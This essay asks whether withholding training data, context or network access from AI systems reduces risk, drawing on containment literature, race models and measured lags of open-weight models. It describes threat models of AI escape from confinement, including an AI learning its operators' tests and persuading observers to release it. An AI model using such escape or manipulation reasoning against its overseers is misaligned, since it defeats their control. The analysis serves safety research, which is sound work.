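# Does restricting an AI's information reduce the threat it poses?

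## The argument that restriction only postpones the danger

An AI system's abilities depend heavily on what it has learned and what it can look up, so some developers try to make their systems less dangerous by withholding information. They leave certain subjects out of the training data, keep certain documents away from the finished system, or run it on computers with no internet connection. A recurring objection, with roots in the 1990s, is that these measures only delay the danger, because a later developer will supply whatever an earlier one withholds.

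In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model, so outsiders will be able to download its trained parameters (the "weights"), run the model themselves and alter it. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from the model's training material. The model then scored lower on the company's own test of hacking skill than a similar version without the measures. Nobody outside the company has verified that result. If it holds, the model is less useful for breaking into computers, but outsiders may still try to train the missing skills back in, and other companies are building models of their own. The restriction may lead to fewer break-ins in the end, or the same number may happen somewhat later.

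The threat from the restricted AI, here Kimi K3.1 Pro, is easily confused with the threat from AI in general, which includes every model that anyone else builds. Moonshot could make its own model safer without reducing the general threat.

### What a builder can withhold, and from what danger

An AI's information supply is everything it can learn from. For a language model this comes to three things.

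Training data is the material a model learns from before anyone uses it. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage, when the model learns from a very large body of text or other data. The developer, or someone else who has the weights, can later train the model further on a smaller set, which is called fine-tuning. Developers restrict training data by filtering it, deleting the chosen material so that the model does not learn it.

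Context is the text a model receives during use, such as a user's question, an attached document or a page of search results. A model that was not trained on a particular chemistry paper can still read it if somebody pastes it into the context. Filtering the training data therefore does little to stop a user who already has the missing document and only needs help understanding it.

Network access is any connection over which the AI can fetch information for itself. Unlike the rest of the AI's information supply, it usually carries traffic both ways. An AI that can request a web page can also send something out, so a developer who cuts the connection limits what the AI can do as well as what it can know. Containment means keeping an AI in an environment where it and the outside world can reach each other only through chosen channels. Older writings call this "boxing" or "confinement".

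Builders hope to reduce two kinds of danger in these ways. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI as a tool, for instance to write malicious software. Loss of control is harm caused by the AI's own conduct, against its operators' wishes. Different information matters to each. Someone planning a poisoning would want recipes, while an AI working against its operators would benefit more from knowing how they test it, how their computers are set up and how to escape them.

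### The premises

The objection to all such measures, the postponement argument, goes like this:

1. An AI with a restricted information supply is less dangerous than the same AI without the restriction, for as long as the restriction lasts.
2. The restriction makes the AI less useful.
3. Other builders therefore gain by leaving their own AIs unrestricted.
4. Sooner or later one of them builds an unrestricted AI that is at least as capable.
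5. So restriction only delays the danger.

The first four lines are empirical. Somebody could test an AI with and without a piece of information and find no difference in danger, or no difference in usefulness. If customers, insurers or courts turn out to punish builders who leave all the information in, the gain in line 3 shrinks or disappears. Line 4 is a forecast of what many competing organisations will do "sooner or later". Since that could mean next month or next century, the forecast is hard to refute but also rather weak.

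Line 5, the conclusion, does not follow from the lines above it. They imply that an unrestricted AI will arrive, but the word "only" adds that the delay was worth nothing. That requires the further premise that nothing useful happens during the lag between one builder's withholding something and another builder's supplying it. Yet software companies might use the lag to repair the weaknesses that the later AI would have exploited. Researchers might learn how to give an AI goals that are safe to act on. Governments might agree on a rule that binds the later builder too, in which case line 4 also fails. The value of a lag depends on its length and on the speed of this other work, and can partly be calculated.

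The argument also assumes that the full danger arrives with the first unrestricted AI. That may be right for loss of control, if a single sufficiently capable system could do irreparable damage. It is a poor description of misuse, where the danger also depends on how many people can use the AI. If every developer but one withholds the instructions for some weapon, the exception still matters, but far fewer people are in a position to do harm if that developer's model is expensive to run and kept behind a company login than if it is a file anyone can copy.

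Premise 1 is the least disputed, even among pessimists. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, confined AIs that can only answer questions are not particularly safe, because people may fall for tricks or come to depend on them, but they are "still strictly safer than general AIs". If premise 1 is true, restricting an AI's information does reduce the threat from that AI, but the postponement argument is about the threat from everyone else's AIs.

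### Competition

The claim about competition has the longest history. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge thought no one could prevent it. He argued that work would continue even if all the world's governments were in deadly fear of the outcome, because each advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military and even artistic advantage. Laws or customs against such advances would merely ensure "that someone else will get them first".

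Vinge applied the same reasoning to measures that stop short of a ban. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could constrain superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement and examine their results safely. Vinge rejected physical confinement on separate grounds, arguing that a much faster mind would find a way out. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine clearly inferior to unrestricted versions, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. This argument contains premises 2, 3 and 4. Vinge was writing about rules of conduct, but his reasoning also applies to missing information if buyers or generals would pay for that information. It doesn't apply otherwise.

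Vinge offered no case history, and the historical record is mixed. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed other people's proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had called for an end to AGI research, citing societies that gave up technologies. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently abandoned the insecticide DDT and the refrigerant gases known as CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy were not persuaded, because Japan fought in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and DDT and CFCs had reasonable alternatives, which AGI probably does not. They found no precedent for permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology.

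This history is good evidence for premise 4 but poor evidence that restriction only postpones the danger, because Japan and China took generations to reverse course. A delay that long would transform the problem of AI risk. But an AI builder may not get even a small fraction of it, since the rivals of a modern AI company can follow its work closely and are already trying to overtake it.

Vinge argued that competition makes superhuman intelligence inevitable, but he added that people start the process and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He thought some conditions would be less hostile to humanity than others, though he admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. If initial conditions matter, it also matters how much time people have to arrange them.

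### Why a later builder would lift the restriction

Sotala and Yampolskiy treat restriction as one of what they call external constraints, which are limits imposed on an AGI from outside to reduce the damage it can do. They report a consensus in the literature that such constraints "might buy time" with less advanced systems but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. They add that a freely acting AGI could serve its creators better than a constrained one, which makes it less likely that all creators will adopt the constraints. In one of their examples, an AGI that did not know that humans exist would be less likely to manipulate them, but it would also be fit for far fewer tasks.

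They conclude that external constraints could solve the problem in general only if all successful AGI projects adopted them, "at least until safe AGIs were developed". On this view, restriction would not have to be permanent. They also thought that constraints on systems of limited intelligence could help researchers develop more intelligent ones while keeping them safe, which would be a direct benefit of the delay.

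A year later, Sotala (2016) made the postponement argument most plainly in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. He wrote that a cautious group's success in containing its AI "may be of limited benefit" if another group later builds one and deliberately sets it free. He then gave four kinds of reason why a group might do so.

Sotala discussed competition first and at the greatest length. A company that lets an AI run its business may outperform one that insists on human managers. Established firms have more to lose from a malfunction and may hold back, but that gives startups an opening. Sotala pointed to algorithmic trading, where firms already trusted software with enormous sums. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, and the industry continued to trade this way. He saw the same pressure in the armed forces. The US military was seeking to have human operators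 supervise robotic weapons and intervene if something went wrong, rather than give each order.

The remaining reasons have less to do with profit. Some builders might think it wrong to confine a mind, or come to see the AI as something like their child. Others might be confident, rightly or wrongly, that their system was too weak to do harm or that its values matched their own. Some might be desperate. Sotala drew on James Miller's observation that a person close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally release a dangerous AGI if it offered even a small chance of escaping near-certain death. Sotala's later summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), added criminal and terrorist motives to the list.

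These reasons make premise 4 more robust, because they do not all depend on a commercial advantage. A regulator who made unrestricted AIs unprofitable would still have to deal with the zealot and the general facing defeat. But Sotala was explaining why people might let an AI *act* freely, and some of the reasons apply better than others to giving it information. Commercial pressure favours network access and generous context, since an assistant is worth more if it can read its user's email. Neither commercial pressure nor concern for the AI's freedom gives anyone much reason to restore a few deleted papers on making a pathogen. A terrorist, however, wants exactly the material that a careful developer removes, and may have no interest in setting the AI free. Any forecast of how long a restriction will last therefore has to start with what was withheld and who would want it back.

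### How much usefulness a restriction costs

The competitive version of the argument depends mostly on premise 2, whose truth is a matter of degree. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) worried that existing proposals for containing a superintelligent AGI "seem too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects", and they sorted the proposals by how much they would burden a developer. Light containment is about as burdensome as using an ordinary software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy containment severely hinders performance, ease of development or the AGI's usefulness. Putting the computer's power switch within easy reach adds almost no burden. Limiting the AGI's output to answers to a few multiple-choice questions might stop it from persuading its operators, but it would also make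 the AGI far less useful and much harder to study.

They answered the economic objection by looking for cheaper containment. They proposed layering familiar security tools, such as programs that restrict which files and devices another program can use, so that an AGI that broke through one barrier would meet the next and set off an alarm. No existing software met all their requirements, but they believed developers could build a secure container mostly from existing techniques. They thought light containment was all that the research of their day needed or was likely to adopt, but that it was unlikely to suffice for AGIs with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves. A builder may therefore find the cheaper measures too weak by the time they are needed. They also noted that developers may undo even a physical disconnection from the internet by creating unintended connections to get around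 technical problems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a much harder line in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI whose computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete, with nobody allowed near them, would be "safe, but useless", because it could not cure cancer or invent anything. They argue that people build AI to change the world, so they will open a channel to it, and any channel that lets the AI do good also lets it do harm. They observe that AI companies are already making every effort to connect their systems to the internet, because an AI that can browse and read email makes more money. If one company constrained its AI so tightly that it could not act, they argue, control of the future would pass to an AI from a more reckless builder.

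This argument seems accurate about what companies have done with network access, but it doesn't show that restriction in general only postpones the danger. It compares an AI that can affect nothing with an AI that can affect the world, and most actual restrictions lie between the two. Moonshot said that it had removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro and retained general coding skills. If that is even roughly true, the model can still affect the world but is less dangerous than it could have been. Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply for the case they care about most, an AI much smarter than its makers, which might use ordinary skills in ways nobody had thought to block. That reply is weaker when the concern is people of ordinary ability misusing today's models.

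### Restriction alone, and restriction at all

Even if the argument succeeds on its strongest reading, and an unrestricted AI is coming whatever any one builder does, it is only a reason not to rely on restriction alone. Restriction can still be worthwhile if other protections stay in place, just as a lock that a determined burglar will eventually defeat can be worth fitting if the householder keeps the insurance.

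Sotala and Yampolskiy reached much the same verdict on confinement. They wrote that it could help a cautious team but would not stop others from building unsafe AGIs, and they still listed it among the most promising proposals for the medium term. They valued it as "a first line of defense" for a project that arrives at AGI unexpectedly, having spent little on security, with a system still limited enough for confinement to work. Such a team will use a safeguard only if one is already available, so Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested developing confinement software that is cheap and easy to deploy. This protects people from the accident that the team would otherwise have had, even if other builders don't confine their systems.

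Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that elementary confinement might give researchers a false sense of security, so that they believe they have done their duty and neglect the harder work of making the AI safe in itself. That neglect could in principle do more harm than the confinement prevents. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave no evidence of how often this happens, and called themselves only "somewhat cautious" in recommending the techniques. The worry seems most serious where a restriction is easy to advertise and hard for outsiders to check. A company can announce in one sentence that it has filtered its data, but finding out what its model can still do takes skilled testers and a good deal of time.

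The other drawback, which Yudkowsky and Soares raise, is more damaging because it applies to restriction itself and not only to complacency about it. If a careful builder loses its lead by restricting its AI, the most capable AI may end up with somebody who takes fewer precautions of every kind. The size of that risk again depends on premise 2. A company that cuts its main product off from the internet while its rivals do not could lose much of its market, but one that removes a narrow body of dangerous material from a general-purpose model may lose hardly any customers, in which case a reckless competitor gains very little.

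## What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts, what people do with the time, and who is ahead when it ends. Nobody knows these things well for AI, so the risk percentages in the worked examples are illustrative, but the figures for how far some models trail others come from tests.

### How soon another builder supplies the information

Suppose one builder withholds a piece of information, and n other builders could each supply it to their own AIs. If each of them has the same chance p of doing so in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them supplies it is

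1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of ten builders has a 10% chance of giving in each year, the chance that at least one gives in within a year is 65%. With twenty builders, it is 88%. On average, a single builder would hold out for ten years, but the first of ten would give in after about a year and a half.

This can happen even if no builder is greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group of agents who care only about the common good. Each can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and will take it if they judge its value to be positive. Their judgments contain random errors. If the step is harmful, most of them will see that, but one who badly overestimates its value will still take it. A larger group is more likely to contain such an agent. The paper calls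 this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the step, V, plus an error. When V is negative, p is the chance that the error is large enough to make the step look worthwhile, and the formula above gives the chance that at least one agent takes it. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, then p is about 16%, and a group of four takes the harmful step about half the time.

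The curse weakens quickly as the step gets worse. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of twenty agents acts is 97% when V is −1, 37% when V is −2 and under 3% when V is −3. So well-meaning builders are much more likely to restore material whose danger is debatable, such as hacking techniques that defenders also need, than instructions for starting a plague. The calculation doesn't apply to terrorists, who aren't trying to serve the common good.

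Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case of withheld information. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. An estimate of how long the secret would last, based on the number of governments that held it, would have missed the magazine's staff. The same difficulty arises with AI, because n includes everyone able to restore the missing information, and some of them may not yet work in the field.

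Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their reasoning, defer to a vote or an institution, or demand a larger apparent benefit before acting alone. An AI builder who noticed that every competitor had left out some material could treat that as evidence that the material is dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many unilateral acts seem to have turned out well, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession as part of its case against them. The forecast that somebody will eventually act alone is the same whether or not such acts are good on balance.

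The 65% yearly chance in the first example assumes that the ten builders decide independently. Real AI builders are hardly independent, because they read the same research, compete for the same customers and answer to some of the same governments. If all ten made a single joint decision, the yearly chance would be 10%.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the missing information is worth having. If it is, each builder has a 20% chance of supplying it each year, and if it isn't, nobody ever does. Each builder's chance of supplying it in the first year is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is now 45%. If nobody supplies it that year, it is probably worthless to them, and the chance that somebody will in the second year drops to about 9%. Somebody is practically certain to supply the information eventually if the builders are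 independent, but here there is an even chance that nobody ever will. Anyone who claims that a later builder will lift the restriction "sooner or later" therefore needs some reason to think that builders want the missing information.

Correlation between builders' choices can also undermine restriction. If one builder restores the information and wins customers as a result, others may do the same. There would then be many more unrestricted AIs, which matters a lot for misuse, though the first would arrive no earlier.

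### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can estimate the lag for today's language models by comparing the best closed models, which stay on their makers' computers, with the best open-weight ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average rose to six months when they required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up to. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

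The true gap may be larger. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public tests. They also note that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

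The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the lag in hacking ability separately. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them and its simulated networks had no active defenders.

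AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model at the time. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model scored 32.2% on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder judged this consistent with a lag of four to seven months.

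The Decoder also offered an explanation for Kimi K3's lag in hacking. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. If that is what happened, Anthropic's filters lengthened Kimi K3's lag, particularly in the dangerous skill. So far the evidence is an allegation and a suggestive pattern of scores.

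All these figures measure how long open-weight models take to catch up in ability, whether or not anybody withheld information. They are a reasonable first guess at how soon an equally capable unrestricted AI will arrive, but the actual delay could be shorter or longer. Somebody might restore a missing skill to an existing model within weeks, while material that no other developer wants could stay missing for years.

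### What people can do with the time

A delay of a few months could be worth a lot or nothing, depending partly on the kind of risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the distinction between state risks and step risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk lasts as long as a condition does, so the total risk grows with time, as with the risk of an asteroid hitting Earth. A step risk comes once, with a particular change, such as switching on the first AI that nobody could stop. Waiting doesn't increase a step risk, but preparation may reduce it.

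Misuse of a widely available model is mostly a continuing risk. Suppose a model creates a 2% chance per year of a disastrous cyberattack until defenders have repaired the most important systems, which they will finish doing three years from now. If the model appears today, the total risk is 5.9%. If it appears in four months, the exposure is shorter and the risk falls to 5.2%. But if the defenders start work only when the model appears, and then need three years, the risk is 5.9% whenever it appears. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed ones. That access matters because people can prepare better for an ability they can already examine.

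The value of delaying a one-time risk depends on how fast preparation reduces it. The table starts from a risk of 20% and shows how much remains after various delays.

| Delay | Risk halves every year | Risk halves every five years | No preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 months | 15.9% | 19.1% | 20% |
| 1 year | 10% | 17.4% | 20% |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 10% | 20% |

In the last column, the postponement argument holds exactly, since the same danger arrives later. In the middle column it is false, but a four-month lag reduces the risk by less than one percentage point. If defenders of restriction expect lags as short as those Epoch AI and AISI measured, they have to argue either that preparation is fast or that so small a reduction justifies the burden of restriction. The second claim is quite plausible if the danger is a catastrophe and the burden is small.

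### How long it is worth waiting

Delay also has drawbacks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could prevent most of these deaths. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 after a successful launch, which is their life expectancy if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, launching at once gives existing people more expected years of life than never launching if the chance that the launch kills everyone is below about 97%.

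The options are not limited to now and never, and most of Bostrom's paper concerns how long to wait for better safety. He cites a model by Binder (2021) in which it is best to stop waiting when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background risk. In the example where a 20% risk halves every five years, the chance of success starts at 80% and at first grows by about 3.5% of itself per year. Someone with 40 years to live faces roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so waiting is worthwhile at first. After about two years the improvement has slowed to 2.5%, and from then on the risk of dying while waiting outweighs the gain in safety for that person.

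The answer is very different if the aim is the survival of humanity rather than of the people now alive. If the background risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, the same rule recommends waiting about 24 years. Bostrom deliberately took the point of view of existing people. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that he set aside the analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that other important factors would matter to an overall judgment. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays can be best if future generations count. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

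Even on the view Bostrom adopts, some delay is often best. He finds that an early launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Intermediate-to-slow progress justifies the longest delays, though usually still less than ten years. If people value the near future more than the distant future, the best launch date generally moves later, unless life after a successful launch would be much better than life now.

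Bostrom also argues that the value of a delay depends on when it happens. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects rapid progress at first and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He assumed this pattern of progress and did not measure it. If he is right, a delay while a careful builder has a working AI in containment could be worth considerably more than an equal delay before anyone has built one.

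In Bostrom's model, most of the harm from delay comes from postponing cures and other benefits for everybody. A builder who removes hacking data or a few papers on pathogens from a model postpones very few of those benefits. Delay is therefore much easier to justify for such narrow restrictions than for a halt to AI development, even if both gain the same amount of time.

### Who is ahead when the delay ends

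A restriction may also change who builds the most powerful AI. Bostrom lists this as one way a badly executed pause could do harm, since work may shift to less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states. Suppose that a careful builder's AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless builder's carries 30%, that only the first AI matters, and that the careless builder has a 20% chance of being first. The total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If restriction slows the careful builder and raises the careless builder's chance of being first to 40%, the total risk becomes 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%.

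This calculation leaves out the benefit of the restriction, which presumably makes the careful builder's AI safer. To bring the total risk back to 14%, the restriction would have to cut that AI's risk from 10% to about 3.3%. If it only halved that AI's risk, the total would still fall below 14% as long as the careless builder's chance of being first stayed below 36%. A restriction can therefore make the careful builder's AI less dangerous and still increase the overall danger from AI.

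In the example, the careful builder stays equally careful whatever its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops that assumption. In its model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity.

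Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The same cut adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain and loss balance, at s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, they stay at full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity e reduces the two-team risk to zero.

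Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone's capability is public. In the public case, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival is less careful than one far in front. Any restriction that slows its builder down uses up part of that lead and leaves less for other precautions. Published measurements of the lag are useful to defenders, but they also give competitors some of the knowledge that raises the risk in the model.

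Armstrong and colleagues called their model simple, and several of its assumptions favour the postponement argument: the first AI settles everything, safety does not improve with time, and every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. They suggested directing research towards approaches in which skimping on precautions brings little advantage, which corresponds to a high μ. They also suggested building trust between teams or merging them, and mentioned agreements among builders as a way out of the race. The model is a much stronger argument against giving up internet access than against narrow data filtering, which may barely reduce a builder's lead.

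## Could a superintelligence be made safe by keeping it ignorant?

Early proposals for restricting an AI's information concerned a superintelligence, an AI that would far outdo the cleverest humans at almost everything and be much more powerful than today's open-weight models. Its keepers would shut it off from the world, tell it as little as possible and still use its answers. Rival builders don't matter at this stage, because if ignorance cannot protect the keepers from their own machine, restricting its information won't even delay the threat.

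### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called Drexler's idea of confining superintelligent machines "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home, with only a limited data connection to masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that a prisoner in this position would find a way to escape over some years of the prisoner's own time.

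At that ratio, one day for the masters gives the prisoner a million days, or about 2,700 years, to think. A year for the prisoner lasts 32 seconds for the masters, so if the prisoner needs five years to form a plan, they have less than three minutes to notice.

Vinge's argument works only if the prisoner wants to leave, a way out exists, and more thinking will find it. The last condition is doubtful for a machine whose keepers have told it almost nothing. A person locked in at home already knows what a door is, how people behave and roughly what is outside. Thinking faster doesn't supply facts like these, just as a mathematician in a sealed room couldn't find out who is mayor of Lisbon by proving theorems, however long they worked.

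Thinking faster makes the shortage of information worse. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its keepers, a connection that carries a million bits per second delivers only one bit for each second the prisoner experiences. A ten-second wait for a keeper's reply feels like almost four months to the prisoner, and a one-day wait for the result of an experiment feels like 2,700 years.

Vinge himself doubted that speed alone would add much to a mind. He called a mind that was merely faster than a human's "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a very fast dog would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. He expected "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different, though he found it hard to say how. His doubt weakens his argument against confinement, which relies only on the machine's speed, but it does not suggest that a machine that is also cleverer than its keepers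 could be confined.

### How much a clever mind can infer

A clever enough mind might work out most of what its keepers had withheld. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in his May 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, humans with an average IQ of 140 see stars suddenly brighten or dim, one star per second. Each change amounts to one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. After nearly five hours the pattern starts to repeat approximately, and people realise they are receiving a picture, row by row. The full picture takes 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half.

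The next picture comes ten years later. By then physicists have worked out that the first may show objects in five-dimensional space, and the second supports this idea. Later pictures show creatures trying to teach humanity the word for "rock". The humans conclude that their universe is a simulation run by aliens who are not very bright. They eventually outwit the aliens, half a billion years after the aliens began speaking to them, though only three days have passed for the aliens.

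The humans stand for a superintelligence and the aliens for its keepers. Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not be the hypothesis it considered most likely.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the mathematics does set a limit, since N bits can separate at most 2^N hypotheses. But thirty-three bits are enough to pick out one person among eight billion, and for the first picture in the story, 2^N is a number with more than 1.2 million digits. The limit therefore gives little protection to keepers who let through only a few million bits.

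In practice, data rarely come close to that limit. Successive frames of a film mostly repeat one another, and the repetition adds no information. Evidence is also useless for learning about anything unconnected to it. A film of an apple, however long, will not reveal the combination of a safe in the next room. Yudkowsky stated both conditions himself.

Many theories may fit the same few observations. If a camera takes thirty frames per second and an apple starts to fall at the first frame, the apple has dropped about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. Any three heights at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly, so three frames cannot test whether the acceleration is constant. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion. Over 22 millimetres, the difference is less than the width of an atom, which no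 webcam could detect.

titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, argues that Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is wrong, "or at least misleading". It is defensible if it means only that general relativity would be somewhere on the machine's list. Newton's theory is much shorter to write down, so a reasoner that prefers simple theories would rank it higher, and the apple would give it no reason to change its mind. A machine with the right theory somewhere on a very long list doesn't yet know the right theory.

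Drawing up the list of hypotheses also takes work. Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent and gives more weight to simpler ones. It would need infinite computing power. A machine that tried only the hypotheses it could write in 100 bits, at a billion billion per second, would need about 40,000 years. A clever machine would take shortcuts, but it would need a source for them. The humans in the story got theirs from evolution and from centuries of science in a world full of things to study. They also think about sixty billion times faster than the aliens, a far greater advantage than Vinge's factor of a million.

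This kind of inference probably works best for physics, because the same few laws shape everything a camera can see. Facts about particular people and places are much harder to infer from unrelated evidence. Even in the story, the humans can only guess at the aliens' psychology from the pictures, and they learn much more once the aliens talk to them. A machine is therefore likely to stay ignorant longest of accidental facts, such as the layout of a building, provided that nobody gives it related data.

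### A simulated world

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers considered keeping all evidence of the human world from an AI. He proposed creating the first superhuman AIs inside simulated worlds. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of the talk, lists his other conditions as "no red pills", "no external input" and "go slow". The first refers to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill lets people out of a simulation. Chalmers meant that nothing an AI could do inside its world should lead out of it.

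In a paper the following year, he explained why nobody could fully achieve this. An AI that had no effect on people would be pointless, so somebody must at least observe it. Observing it lets information out of the simulated world, and that information affects the observer, who can also give the AI more access. An AI that understood people well enough could behave in a way that made its observers let it out, even if it never exchanged a word with them.

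Information leaking out to the observers is dangerous mainly because of what the AI knows about them. An AI that had never heard of its observers might win them over by accident, but it could not set out to do so. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. He argued that the keepers should not talk to the AI or let it see human texts, and that they should avoid quirks in the simulated world that might reveal something about its designers. He joked that an "unintelligent design" movement inside the simulation would look for evidence of its creators' weaknesses.

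Chalmers thought that a superintelligence would find such clues even where its designers saw none. He concluded that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He offered less support for this than for the claim that observation leaks information. A simulated world might well contain signs that somebody built it without revealing what would persuade its builders.

The simulation may also have to be rich for an AI to become intelligent in it. Some of Chalmers's critics argued that intelligence depends on having a body or a culture. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* that builders could simulate these too. But human designers only know how to copy human culture, and an AI that grew up in a convincing imitation of it would learn a great deal about people from its simulated neighbours.

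Chalmers was more hopeful about early systems, which would be less capable. He recommended putting them in simulated worlds, which he thought almost certainly safer than giving them robot bodies in the real one. If the keepers disliked what they saw, they could leave the AIs in isolation or slow down the simulation's clock. Slowing the clock would also deal with Vinge's prisoner, a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. Slowed by a factor of a million, it would have only one day for each of theirs, but they would have to wait as long as it does for anything useful.

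In one version of the proposal, the simulated world has simple physics and the AIs' minds run separately from it. An AI that looked inside its own head would find no brain, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are different substances. It would also find it harder to study and improve its own thinking. This ignorance could be more useful than ignorance about humans, since it might stop a moderately clever AI from becoming a superintelligence. If it did, the keepers would not get the superintelligence they may have wanted.

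### Machines that only answer questions

Most builders would want to ask their AI something. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. Its companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considers several ways of limiting what an oracle can learn or communicate. It recommends restricting the oracle's output, for example to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". It ranks resetting the oracle after each run next in usefulness, along with running it inside nested virtual machines so that it meets "fake levels of reality", and ranks limiting the oracle's input last.

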